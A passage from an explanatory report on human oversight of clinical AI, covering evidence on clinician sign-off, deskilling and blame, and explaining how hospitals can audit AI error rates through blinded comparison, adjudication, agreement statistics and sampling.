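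The researchers overstate the comparison when they call it compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text, because physicians who copied a sensible assessment could write much the same note as physicians who reached it themselves. The comparison does suggest that PreA did not shift physicians' decisions. It cannot show what they would have done with a wrong assessment, because that requires cases in which the chatbot was wrong. Most randomized trials with planted errors use written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that static vignettes and structured tasks dominate the randomized evidence on diagnostic support from language models. A doctor with a patient in the room can ask another question or repeat an examination, which may expose an error that the doctor would miss in a written case.

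Olawade and colleagues make the broadest claim for human review, that clinicians and AI together outperform either alone. Their article is a narrative review with no pooled estimate or performance benchmarking. They also excluded studies that looked only at fully automated AI, so the review is weak evidence on how a clinician with AI compares with the AI alone.

### Correct outputs that clinicians overturn

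Reviewers can make results worse by rejecting correct outputs. In the notation used earlier, review lowers the number of errors only if ec is greater than (1 − e)w. If 2% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer corrects half of them, review adds more errors than it removes when the reviewer overturns more than about 1% of the correct outputs. This limit falls as the software makes fewer errors. At the NHS trial's rate of one significant miss in 400 cleared films, it would be about one correct output in 800.

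Most decisions require weighing errors by their consequences as well as counting them. Overturning a correct "normal" on a chest X-ray may lead to an unnecessary scan, while catching a tumour the AI missed may save a life. A hospital could reasonably accept many wrongful overrides for each tumour caught. For other decisions, such as starting a drug with serious side effects, a wrongful override could do more harm than a correct one prevents.

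The evidence that clinicians lose accuracy in this way is mostly indirect. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without a language model, alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Time per case was also similar, at 519 seconds with the model and 565 without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, which puts it roughly 14 points above the physicians who could use it.

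The tool outperformed physicians on these cases, but they gained almost nothing from having access to it. Some presumably saw a correct answer and rejected it. Others may not have asked, or may have asked in a way that drew a poor answer. The scores don't show how often each of these happened, so the 14-point gap does not measure wrongful overrides. A study could measure overrides directly by recording each physician's answer before and after seeing the AI's and counting the changes in each direction.

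*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (BMJ Future Health, 2026) says that AI systems alone can outperform humans with access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks, but acknowledges that these tasks do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. In a written case, someone has already picked out the relevant facts, and doing that is a large part of a doctor's work.

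In the trials in Pakistan and the United States, physicians trusted a wrong model too much in one and a good model too little in the other. Both results can occur when physicians cannot tell reliable outputs from unreliable ones, because they will then accept some errors and reject some correct answers. Urging them to be more sceptical or more trusting only replaces one kind of mistake with the other.

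### Loss of skill after routine use

Sign-off also depends on clinicians keeping the skill to do the task themselves. A Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in Zhou (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, raised the possibility that routine AI use erodes that skill. In late 2021, four centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

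The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. In an earlier experiment that Zhou cites, people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes over a shorter distance when the software was on, which may explain the drop.

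This was an observational study, so something other than AI exposure may have caused the fall. The patients before and after exposure differed, although the later group had more men, which should have raised detection because doctors find more adenomas in men. Other differences may have gone unmeasured. Zhou notes that the study did not report withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the instrument out, which can strongly affect detection. It is also unclear whether the later patients who had colonoscopies without AI were chosen at random. The average number of advanced adenomas per procedure barely changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone had reduced the doctors' skill.

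A Norwegian study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
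| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Their later rate was higher than their first only before adjustment for the patients they saw and other factors. Experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage.

The Norwegian study was prospective and larger, but it does not settle the question. It had no comparison group that never used AI, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%, close to the Polish result. The doctors in Norway had also stopped using the software, while those in Poland were still alternating between examinations with and without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study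 by Okumura and colleagues, offers further reassurance about AI-assisted colonoscopy.

If doctors' skill does decline, trials that compare AI-assisted doctors with the same doctors unassisted would overstate the software's benefit, a possibility that Budzyń and colleagues raise. A hospital that uses its own clinicians to check the AI would also be measuring it against a weakening standard.

### Physician involvement and blame

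The risk of blame and legal action gives hospitals a reason to keep clinicians involved, regardless of how many errors they catch. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes two experiments in which Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would react to a hospital after medical care had injured a patient. People held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to take legal action, when the event involved AI than when it involved only a human doctor.

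The second experiment varied the doctor's role. In autonomous collaboration, the AI did the main task under limited oversight. In sequential collaboration, the doctor reviewed or built on the AI's output. In interactive collaboration, the doctor combined the AI's input with an independent assessment. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less in the interactive case and said they were less likely to complain.

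These experiments measure reactions to an imagined injury, so they don't show whether the doctor's involvement prevents one. A hospital could earn the same goodwill by making its doctors visible without giving them time to check anything. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) argues that human oversight already works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection, partly because clinicians' working conditions keep them from seriously questioning the output. Still, participants preferred a more demanding arrangement than the sequential one, which corresponds to ordinary sign-off. In the preferred arrangement, the doctor makes an independent assessment and so has something to compare the output with.

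### Conditions for meaningful oversight

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes four conditions that Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen propose for a clinician's judgment to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. The three want hospitals to provide for these from the purchase of a system until its retirement, so that safety does not depend on individual vigilance.

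A clinic can record a signature on every case even when reviewers lack the time, authority or opportunity to correct errors. A radiologist may know a tool's weaknesses but have only seconds to read each film. A nurse may spot an error but lack the authority to overrule the system. If a message goes to the patient before review, the reviewer can only send a correction.

Training, time and the freedom to reject AI advice may not be enough to protect clinicians from its errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training, an average of 12.5 minutes per case and complete freedom to reject ChatGPT's advice, yet the flawed advice still lowered their scores. Their training covered language models in general, so they did not know which recommendations were likely to be wrong. The traffic lights in the later trial gave a rough indication of this. Together, the two trials suggest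 that clinicians need to know where a system fails, which a hospital can learn only by measuring the system's errors.

W. Nicholson Price II of the University of Michigan Law School argues that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each AI recommendation and use it safely, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

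Some hospital leaders agree, for practical reasons. Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* reports a panel discussion in which Sri Adusumalli, chief health information officer at Penn Medicine, said humans are "terrible at vigilance" over algorithms. He called relying on a human in the loop as the main safeguard "not sustainable" and said there are not enough humans. Michael Pfeffer, chief information and digital officer at Stanford Health Care, said a human check is neither feasible nor necessary in every instance. He said physicians increasingly trust AI and will not check every summary and citation.

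The experiments support Adusumalli's point about vigilance. His point about numbers is harder to assess because the discussion dealt largely with the extra patients AI identifies and the shortage of appointments and heart scans for them. Dropping sign-off would free some clinician time, but those patients would still need appointments. Both objections apply mainly to checking every output, and much less to a blinded review of a few dozen selected cases.

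## How a blinded comparison is carried out

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its chest X-ray software is wrong. The hospital takes 1,000 films that the software has sorted into abnormal (positive) and normal (negative), and has a radiologist read them without seeing the software's results. The main tasks are to keep those results from influencing the radiologist and to decide which is right when the two differ.

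### Drawing the case and hiding the AI's answer

A coordinator draws the films from everything the software processed, using a rule fixed in advance, usually random selection. If clinicians pick the films themselves, they will pick the ones that already worry them, and the error rate among those is a poor guide to the rest. For each film, the coordinator stores the software's output and version number. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) discuss AI graders, which are language models that score the output of other AI systems. They note that a vendor's update to the underlying model creates a new version of the grader, even if the product keeps its name. The same applies to the X-ray software, so results from before and after an update should be reported separately.

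Hiding the AI's output from the reader is easier than removing its traces. The software may have drawn a box on a copy of the image or moved the film up the worklist. The original report may mention the AI's finding. A CT scan ordered the same afternoon also shows that the film raised concern. The safest rule is to show the reader only what existed when the software ran, which means the image, the referral and the earlier history.

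In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital admissions to language models day by day, and had to hide what the real doctors had thought. They withheld the doctors' assessments, plans, diagnoses and discharge orders, then searched the remaining text for leaks. In 79 of 96 records from a Chinese hospital, the admission note still contained the diagnosis from the outpatient referral. This was acceptable because the hospital's doctors had also known it at admission. A hospital hiding AI output needs a similar search, because deleting the AI field from a record doesn't remove a conclusion that someone has copied into a note.

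### Taking the clinician's judgment

The clinician answers the same question as the software, using the same categories, and the review system locks the clinician's answer before revealing anything else. If the software returns "normal" or "abnormal" but the clinician writes a paragraph, someone has to assign that paragraph to a category, and that person may be influenced by knowing what the software concluded.

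Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that several clinicians judge the same cases by the same written criteria. On the first pass, none of them should know the AI grader's score, its confidence or the other clinicians' ratings. The team should keep these original ratings even after settling disagreements, because the ratings show how much clinicians differ. If two radiologists disagree on 5% of films, a 5% disagreement between one of them and the software is not evidence that the software is less accurate.

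### Measuring agreement

Suppose the comparison of the 1,000 films comes out like this:

| | Clinician: positive | Clinician: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: positive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| AI: negative | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The AI and the clinician agree on 950 films, or 95%. That sounds better than it is, because both call most films normal and would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

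κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each reader labeled films at random but kept the same share of positives. The AI labels 10% of films positive and the clinician 11%. By chance, both would label 0.10 × 0.11 = 1.1% of films positive and 0.90 × 0.89 = 80.1% negative, so they would agree on 81.2%. With observed agreement of 95%, kappa is (0.95 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) = 0.138 / 0.188, or about 0.73. This means the two readers achieved about 73% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

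Kappa depends heavily on how common positives are. Suppose that, out of 1,000 films, both readers called 5 positive and 945 negative, and each called another 25 positive that the other called negative. Agreement would still be 95%, but kappa would be only 0.14. A hospital that compares kappas from two clinics with different amounts of disease may therefore see a difference that has little to do with the software.

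Kappa also treats misses and false alarms alike. Swapping the 20 and the 30 in the table would leave it at 0.73. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example with 100 AI-written notes, five of them unsafe. One AI grader passes all five unsafe notes, and another catches all five but raises five false alarms. Both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes, although only the second is useful as a safeguard. Kappa does distinguish them here, at 0 for the first and about 0.64 for the second, but a reader still needs the counts to see which kind of error each grader made.

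Until the hospital has a reference standard, it can't tell whether the clinician or the AI is right. It can report only positive and negative percent agreement, which are the shares of the clinician's positives and negatives that the AI matched. Here they are 80 of 110 (73%) and 870 of 890 (98%). The arithmetic is the same as for sensitivity and specificity, but without assuming that the clinician is correct.

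### Settling the disagreements

The 50 disputed films go to an adjudicator, who should not know which answer came from the software. The coordinator puts both answers into the same format, labels them A and B and shuffles the order. Reviewers in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) used a similar method when two language models labelled health queries differently. They chose between the labels without knowing which model had produced each one, and they did not systematically favour either model.

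An adjudicator must also be free to reject both answers. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes how two annotators answered questions about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and a senior haematologist settled their differences. The haematologist worked from the same records, with the same cut-off date, and saw both answers side by side with their supporting evidence and comments. The haematologist could adopt either answer or give a third. If only one annotator had answered, the haematologist checked that answer instead of accepting it by default.

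The myeloma study also sorted the disagreements into five types, including one for answers that mean the same thing and differ only in phrasing, abbreviation or format. Without this category, a difference between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" would count as an error on one side.

When one of the two readers is software, showing the adjudicator the comments may reveal which reader it is, because its explanation may be long and fluent. A hospital could ask the adjudicator to read the film before seeing answers A and B. It could also ask the adjudicator to guess the source of each answer, as the echocardiography trial did with its cardiologists, to check whether the blinding worked.

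A panel can replace a single adjudicator. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians marked a language model's answers to 79 questions about patient records, and the majority vote set the final label. The physicians did not know which model had answered, under which settings, or how an AI grader had judged the answer. The sample deliberately included answers that the grader had marked correct. Agreement among the physicians was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of 0.566. Three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so the final label does not show whether the vote was unanimous or split.

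Using another AI as the adjudicator costs almost nothing, but Abou Mrad and colleagues give several reasons for caution. In one evaluation of advice on children's care, AI graders agreed with one another more than they did with physicians. In another study, which tested eight grader designs, language models could barely tell an intact clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. In an audit of commercial note-writing software, changing only the grader's instruction raised the share of suspected errors the grader confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. An AI adjudicator may also favor the first AI's answer because both make the same mistake.

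### Adding biopsy and follow-up

An adjudicator's decision is still an opinion, which a biopsy or a later event can show to be wrong. For some tasks, such evidence is already recorded. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention a surgical risk calculator, based on data from 1.4 million patients, whose predictions could be checked against recorded deaths and complications. A model that read retinal photographs had no recorded outcome to be checked against, so its developers used the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists.

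In the worked example, the 130 films that at least one reader called positive may lead to a biopsy or other tests. For the 870 that both called negative, the hospital has to rely on follow-up. If follow-up is too short, it will miss slow-growing tumours, and if it is too long, it will include tumours that did not exist when the film was taken. When a cancer turns up, a radiologist has to review the original film and decide whether the cancer was visible, preferably with some cancer-free films mixed in so that the radiologist doesn't know which films to suspect.

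### Grading the harm

Once the hospital knows which answers were wrong, it grades how much each error could matter. Chen and colleagues use a scale of potential harm from 0 to 3:

| Level | Foreseeable consequence |
|---|---|
| 0, none | No adverse clinical consequence |
| 1, mild | Minor, brief or easily reversed, such as an unnecessary low-risk test |
| 2, moderate | Clinically significant, such as delayed treatment or avoidable deterioration |
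| 3, severe | Life-threatening deterioration, irreversible organ injury, permanent disability or death |

Graders rate the harm that could foreseeably have resulted if staff had followed the output, regardless of what happened to the patient. On this scale, a missed collapsed lung could be a 3, and an overlooked old rib fracture would probably be a 0. Decisions rated 2 or above count as potentially unsafe.

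A separate scale covers clinical validity, meaning whether the decision was defensible on the evidence available at the time. Keeping the scales apart is sensible because an unjustified blood test harms almost nobody, while a defensible drug choice can still carry real risk.

AI graders seem to overstate severity. Chen and colleagues found that theirs rated 50.0% of decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% under the physicians' reference standard. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a small test with a similar result. A clinician graded 20 facts from clinical notes without seeing the grades that two language models had agreed on. Of the seven facts the models rated critical, the clinician rated three critical and four lower. The sample is too small to establish much, but a hospital that lets software judge the severity of harm could end up with a very different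 safety record from one where physicians judge it.

### Why adjudicating only disagreements flatters the AI

Sending only the 50 disputed films to the adjudicator saves a lot of work. Statisticians call this discrepant analysis. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) defines it as assuming that a result is correct whenever the two tests agree, and using a third test only when they differ.

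If all 80 shared positives show disease, along with 10 of the 20 films that only the AI flagged and 20 of the 30 that only the clinician flagged, the hospital knows of 110 diseased patients. The AI flagged 90 of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 90/110, or 82%. The clinician flagged 100, for an apparent sensitivity of 91%.

These figures assume that all 870 shared negatives are healthy. If the hospital re-reads a random sample of them and finds missed disease in 1%, that implies about 8.7 more diseased patients, whom both readers missed. The AI's sensitivity then falls to 90/118.7, or about 76%, and the clinician's falls to 84%. The number of diseased patients among the 900 films that the AI called normal rises from 20 to nearly 29, which is the figure that matters most to a hospital thinking of leaving those films unread.

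Leaving out shared misses always overstates the AI's sensitivity, because they add patients to the denominator and none to the numerator. Treating every shared positive as correct can also overstate the AI's positive predictive value. If 4 of the 80 shared positives were false alarms, that value would be 86% instead of the apparent 90%.

Software and radiologists are also likely to make some of the same mistakes. Developers often train imaging software on radiologists' labels, so it may learn to overlook what radiologists overlook. Some disease is hard for either to see, such as a nodule behind the heart. To find shared mistakes, the adjudicator reviews some of the agreements too, mixed in with the disagreements so that the adjudicator can't tell them apart. If 1% of shared negatives are missed cases, a sample of 100 would contain one on average, so a small sample gives only a rough correction.

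### Estimating accuracy when no reader is fully reliable

If biopsies are rare and the adjudicator also makes mistakes, the hospital has no firm reference standard. A latent class model can still estimate accuracy from the pattern of agreement among readers, treating each patient's true status as an unknown, or latent, quantity.

In the worked example, the clinician found 100 diseased patients. The AI found 90, of whom 80 were also found by the clinician and 10 were not. If the AI is equally likely to spot disease whether or not the clinician did, it finds 80% of all cases. The total is then 90/0.80 = 112.5 cases, including 2.5 that both missed.

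That calculation still trusts the adjudicator to say which positives are real. A latent class model drops this trust as well. With three readers who each say yes or no, there are eight possible patterns of answers. If π is the prevalence, and Se and Sp are each reader's sensitivity and specificity, the expected share of cases in which all three say yes is

π × Se₁ × Se₂ × Se₃ + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − Sp₃).

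The first term covers diseased patients whom all three readers flagged, and the second covers healthy patients whom all three wrongly flagged. The other seven patterns have similar formulas. A computer then searches for the values of π, Se and Sp that best reproduce the observed shares.

Two readers of films from a single population do not supply enough data to estimate the model's five unknowns, which are the prevalence and two accuracy figures for each reader. Their answers form four patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data contain only three independent numbers. Many combinations of the unknowns would fit these equally well. Three readers supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is a statistical reason to have a third source, apart from its use in settling disputes. Two readers can suffice if they read films from two populations with different prevalence and their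 accuracy is the same in both.

All of this assumes conditional independence, meaning that among patients with the same true status, one reader's answer carries no information about another's. That assumption failed in the earlier example. Under independence, the expected number of shared misses was 2.5, but the random sample suggested 8.7, so the model would have estimated the AI's sensitivity at 80% when it was about 76%.

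Adding a third reader doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Suppose 5% of diseased films show nothing that anyone can see, and three readers who never raise false alarms each catch 90% of the others. Each reader's true sensitivity is 85.5%, but a latent class model would report 90% because it would count the invisible cases as healthy. The model would also fit the data perfectly. Three readers provide seven independent numbers to estimate seven unknowns, which leaves no data to test the assumption that readers err independently. With more readers, an analyst can model shared errors, but the estimate then depends on the form the analyst chooses for them. A latent class estimate is therefore best used to supplement a check of randomly selected cases on which the readers agree. That check would at least catch the shared errors that a fresh reader can see.

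### Two audit designs from 2026

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose that clinicians review a random sample of the cases that an AI grader did not flag, to estimate how many contain problems it missed. When disagreement triggers adjudication, clinicians should also review a random sample of agreements, since both sides may have made the same error. The auditors should not know the grader's verdict. Samples chosen because they are high-risk should be analyzed separately. The article is a proposal and reports no audit, and they say that the feasibility and benefits of its requirements still need testing.

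In an audit by Chen and colleagues, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds worked in rotating groups of three to rate 1,372 decisions by language models. The audit used the middle rating unless the three ratings were far apart, for instance by two or more levels of harm, or one annotator disputed a critical action such as a discharge. The 23.0% of decisions that met either condition went to one of three senior physicians, who did not see the AI grader's ratings.

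To test this rule, the senior physicians also reviewed a random 10% of the decisions that had not been referred. They changed only 2.0% of the ratings between safe and unsafe or between defensible and unacceptable. This is reassuring, but the sample was about 106 decisions, so 2.0% is about two. The senior physicians could also see the three annotators' ratings and reasons, which may have discouraged them from disagreeing.

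A second part of the audit covered 150 errors and the corrections a language model had drafted for them. Each annotator first decided whether the original decision was wrong and how harmful it was, and could write a correction before seeing the model's. The annotator then rated four versions of what the AI did afterwards, labelled A to D in random order. The page revealed the drafted correction only after those ratings were locked. Annotators who had written their own correction could compare the model's with it, but some may have skipped this step and gone straight to the ratings.

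Neither design is fully blinded in the sense used here, because the clinicians see the AI's clinical output, which they are rating. They are blinded only to the AI grader's opinion of it. Chen and colleagues' annotators also knew each patient's final diagnosis. Knowing the diagnosis helps them notice risks that were overlooked at the time, but it makes earlier decisions look more obviously wrong than they were. A hospital could use the locked sequence and the random check of agreements, and add an independent reading before either begins.

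### How much reviewers disagree

Comparing AI with a clinician makes sense only if clinicians are reasonably consistent. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026), a study of how language models gather evidence for a diagnosis, human reviewers assessed how well a model had ranked the facts in 100 cases by diagnostic usefulness. Fifty of the cases received two reviews, which differed on at least one judgment in 38 cases.

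This figure needs careful interpretation. The reviewers were assessing a ranking, not making a diagnosis, and the paper does not say that they were blinded. It reports agreement on nine judgments per case, including ratings of quality and confidence. If two reviewers agreed 85% of the time on each of nine unrelated judgments, they would still disagree on at least one in about 77% of cases. On the yes-or-no questions, the reviewers agreed in 90% to 100% of cases. Agreement on the quality ratings, which used a scale of 1 to 5, was little better than chance.

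The same audit shows how kappa depends on prevalence. The reviews agreed in 96% of cases on whether the model had left out critical evidence, but kappa was zero. The formula gives this result when one set of reviews flags an omission in two of the 50 cases and the other set flags none.

Clinicians disagree more about how harmful an error is than about whether it is an error. In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, all ten annotators rated the same 50 suspected errors. They agreed only weakly about which decisions were wrong (Fleiss' kappa 0.28), less about which could cause moderate or severe harm (0.16), and hardly better than chance about which were unacceptable (0.04). Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a similar result from urology, where three specialists read the same 124 consultations and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful.

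A hospital can't count every departure from one clinician's view as an AI error. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest treating questions that have a right answer differently from those that may not. An adjudicator should decide the first kind, such as whether a note kept the instruction to seek emergency care. For the second kind, such as whether a note is complete enough, the hospital should report the range of clinicians' opinions and where the AI falls within it. Forcing a single answer would make the error rate look more precise than it is, and the rate would partly reflect which physician adjudicated.

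### Where blinding fails or is impractical

Blinding works best for images, because the software leaves the image unchanged. It works less well when an AI agent has gathered the evidence. A clinician who reads the transcript of an AI's interview with a patient may not know the AI's conclusion, but can see only the answers to the questions the AI asked.

Ling's results suggest that a model's failure to ask for the right facts could cause many wrong diagnoses. In simulated cases that the model could solve with the full record, it diagnosed 42.0% correctly after requesting facts one at a time for six turns, and 75.7% when given six facts it had picked out after seeing the whole case. In 64.6% of the cases, it never obtained the fact it later ranked as most useful. A blinded clinician working from the same incomplete transcript might well make the same wrong diagnosis, and the comparison would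 record an agreement. The clinician therefore needs the full record or a separate conversation with the patient.

A reviewer has to read a visit note or other written output to judge it, and reading it can influence their judgment. Having the reviewer write a second note from the recording of the visit would give an independent comparison, but it takes far longer. The practical alternative is for the reviewer to check the original note against the recording without being told whether a person or a machine wrote it.

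In a small department, the only available radiologist may remember the film and the software's result. Sending films to another hospital solves this but costs more. If the blinded reader sees a collapsed lung on a film that the software cleared the night before, someone must call the patient at once. The hospital therefore needs a way to break the blind for any patient in danger while keeping the reader's original answer on file.

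An unblinded check is better for finding out why errors happen. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) examined 74 cases in which one human annotator had contradicted seven unanimous AI graders, along with 15 control cases. A senior physician reviewed each case with access to the question, the official answer, the AI's answer, the human decision and any comments. The review identified six recurring patterns, including answers that addressed the right issue in less detail than the official one. Hiding the sources would have removed much of the information the physician needed to identify these patterns.

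Someone also has to look at an error to correct it. Chen and colleagues tested what happened after a language model made its first mistake in a case. Without feedback, the mistake was gone at the next step in 24.0% of cases. Telling the model only that its decision had been rejected raised this to just 24.8%. Explaining the problem and the right action raised it to 73.6%, but someone has to see the original output to write that explanation. New, potentially unsafe problems followed 30.2% of these explanations, compared with 19.7% of rejections without an explanation, so the corrected output also needs checking.

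## How many cases to review and how to choose them

A blinded reading takes a clinician about as long as reading the case without any software, so a hospital that did one for every case would save no time by using AI. Hospitals therefore have to review a sample of cases, and the size of the sample determines how high an error rate could go unnoticed.

### The rule of three

Suppose reviewers check n randomly drawn cases and find no errors. The true error rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance that n cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

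(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the reviewed cases contain no error, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2% for 250 cases and 0.24% for 1,250. The same arithmetic applies to Utah's review quotas for AI prescription renewals.

If the reviewers find errors, the 3 becomes about 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. One error in 250 cases therefore gives an upper bound of 1.9%.

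The bound depends on the number of cases reviewed and hardly at all on the number they were drawn from. If reviewers find no errors in 250 films, the bound is nearly the same whether the films came from a set of 5,000 or 500,000. The bound also assumes that the reviewers recognise every error in those films. If they recognise only 80%, the hospital has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it to 1.5% for 250 films with no errors found.

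### Why missed disease is hard to audit

Suppose software misses disease in 0.2% of the films it calls normal. A review of 1,000 of those films will find two misses on average, and it will find none about 13.5% of the time (0.998¹⁰⁰⁰). If the miss rate doubles, the average rises only to four. About 14% of reviews at the old rate would find four or more misses, and about 24% at the doubled rate would find two or fewer. A hospital that found two misses last year and four this year would therefore have little evidence that the miss rate had changed.

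A hospital needs to re-read about 4,500 films to reliably detect a doubling of the miss rate. At the old rate, a sample of that size contains nine misses on average. If the hospital raises an alarm at 15 or more, it has about a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 79% chance of detecting that the rate has doubled. In the NHS silent trial, the software called 12,422 films normal in a year, so the hospitals would have had to re-read more than a third of them.

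False alarms are much easier to count. The software in that trial had a PPV of 57%, so 100 flagged films would include about 43 false alarms and would be enough to estimate the PPV to within about 10 percentage points. Clinicians look at flagged films anyway, so the count needs little extra reading.

A hospital can combine the results of small audits over time. If it reviewed 100 films a month and found no errors for a year, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to 0.25%. But if the software got worse in October, nine good months would dilute the three bad ones. Hospitals that use the same software could pool their results instead, though a good average across ten hospitals could hide a high error rate at one with a new scanner.

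### The 10% rule for cervical smears

American laboratories have long audited human readers by rechecking a fixed share of their work. Federal rules require a laboratory to review at least 10% of the cervical smear cases that its cytotechnologists, the staff who screen the slides, have read as negative. The reviewer must be a supervisor or a cytotechnologist with additional experience and must look at every slide from each selected case. The selection must include randomly chosen cases and cases from patients with an above-average risk of cervical cancer.

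Reviewing a fixed share of cases gives large laboratories far more information than small ones. If a laboratory with 2,000 negative cases a year re-screens 10% of them, or 200, and finds no errors, the upper bound on its error rate would be 1.5%. A laboratory with 100,000 would re-screen 10,000, and the same result would give a bound of 0.03%. The two would need to review roughly the same number of cases to estimate their error rates with equal precision.

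Like any sampled audit, the rule catches few individual errors. A purely random 10% sample would find at most about a tenth of the missed abnormalities, though including high-risk patients should raise that share. The review is also unblinded, because the reviewers know a colleague has already called the smear negative.

Besides re-screening, the rule requires laboratories to compare smear results with tissue samples, look back at earlier negative cases and keep statistics on both readings. An audit of clinical AI could copy this part of the rule. The tissue gives laboratories a third source of evidence that doesn't depend on either reader's opinion of the smear.

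### Uneven samples and how to weight them

Simple random sampling gives every case the same chance of review, so the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. But reviewers then spend most of their time on cases that are very unlikely to contain an error. A hospital can review a larger share of cases where errors are more likely, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall rate.

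Suppose the software has cleared 10,000 chest X-rays, 1,000 of them from high-risk patients, such as heavy smokers. The hospital audits 500 of the high-risk X-rays and 500 of the other 9,000.

| | Ordinary films | High-risk films | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by software | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Audited | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Misses found | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Cleared films per audited film (weight) | 18 | 2 | |
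| Estimated misses | 18 | 10 | 28 |

Six misses in 1,000 audited films is a rate of 0.6%, but this is too high an estimate for all films because half the sample came from the group with the most misses. Weighting corrects this by multiplying each miss by the number of films it represents, which is one divided by the film's chance of selection. An ordinary film had a 1 in 18 chance, so a miss on one counts as 18. The weighted estimate is 28 misses in 10,000 films, or 0.28%.

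Oversampling can make the overall estimate less precise. In this example, the even split gives a standard error of about 0.19 percentage points, compared with 0.17 for a simple random sample of 1,000. One more or one fewer miss among the ordinary films would move the estimate by 0.18 points. A split of 800 ordinary and 200 high-risk films would lower the standard error to 0.16. But the even split finds about twice as many missed patients as a random sample would, and it measures the miss rate among the people most likely to be harmed.

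### Review triggered by low confidence

A hospital could instead review the cases in which the software is least confident. This often finds more errors per hour of reading, so it is useful for correcting them. It can't measure the overall error rate, because cases above the confidence cut-off are never selected, and weighting the reviewed cases can't correct for their absence.

Confident errors are common enough to matter when choosing which cases to review. A tumour can receive a very low cancer score because it looks like a harmless shadow. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audit questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence. On 375 of the cases, that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56 to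 0.71, depending on the system, where 0.5 is chance. Even on the half of cases where it was most confident, each system got between 16% and 26% of its answers wrong.

Some models also use very few distinct confidence scores. The Gemini models in the test stated 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases, so a hospital could not have set a cut-off to pick out the riskier ones among those cases.

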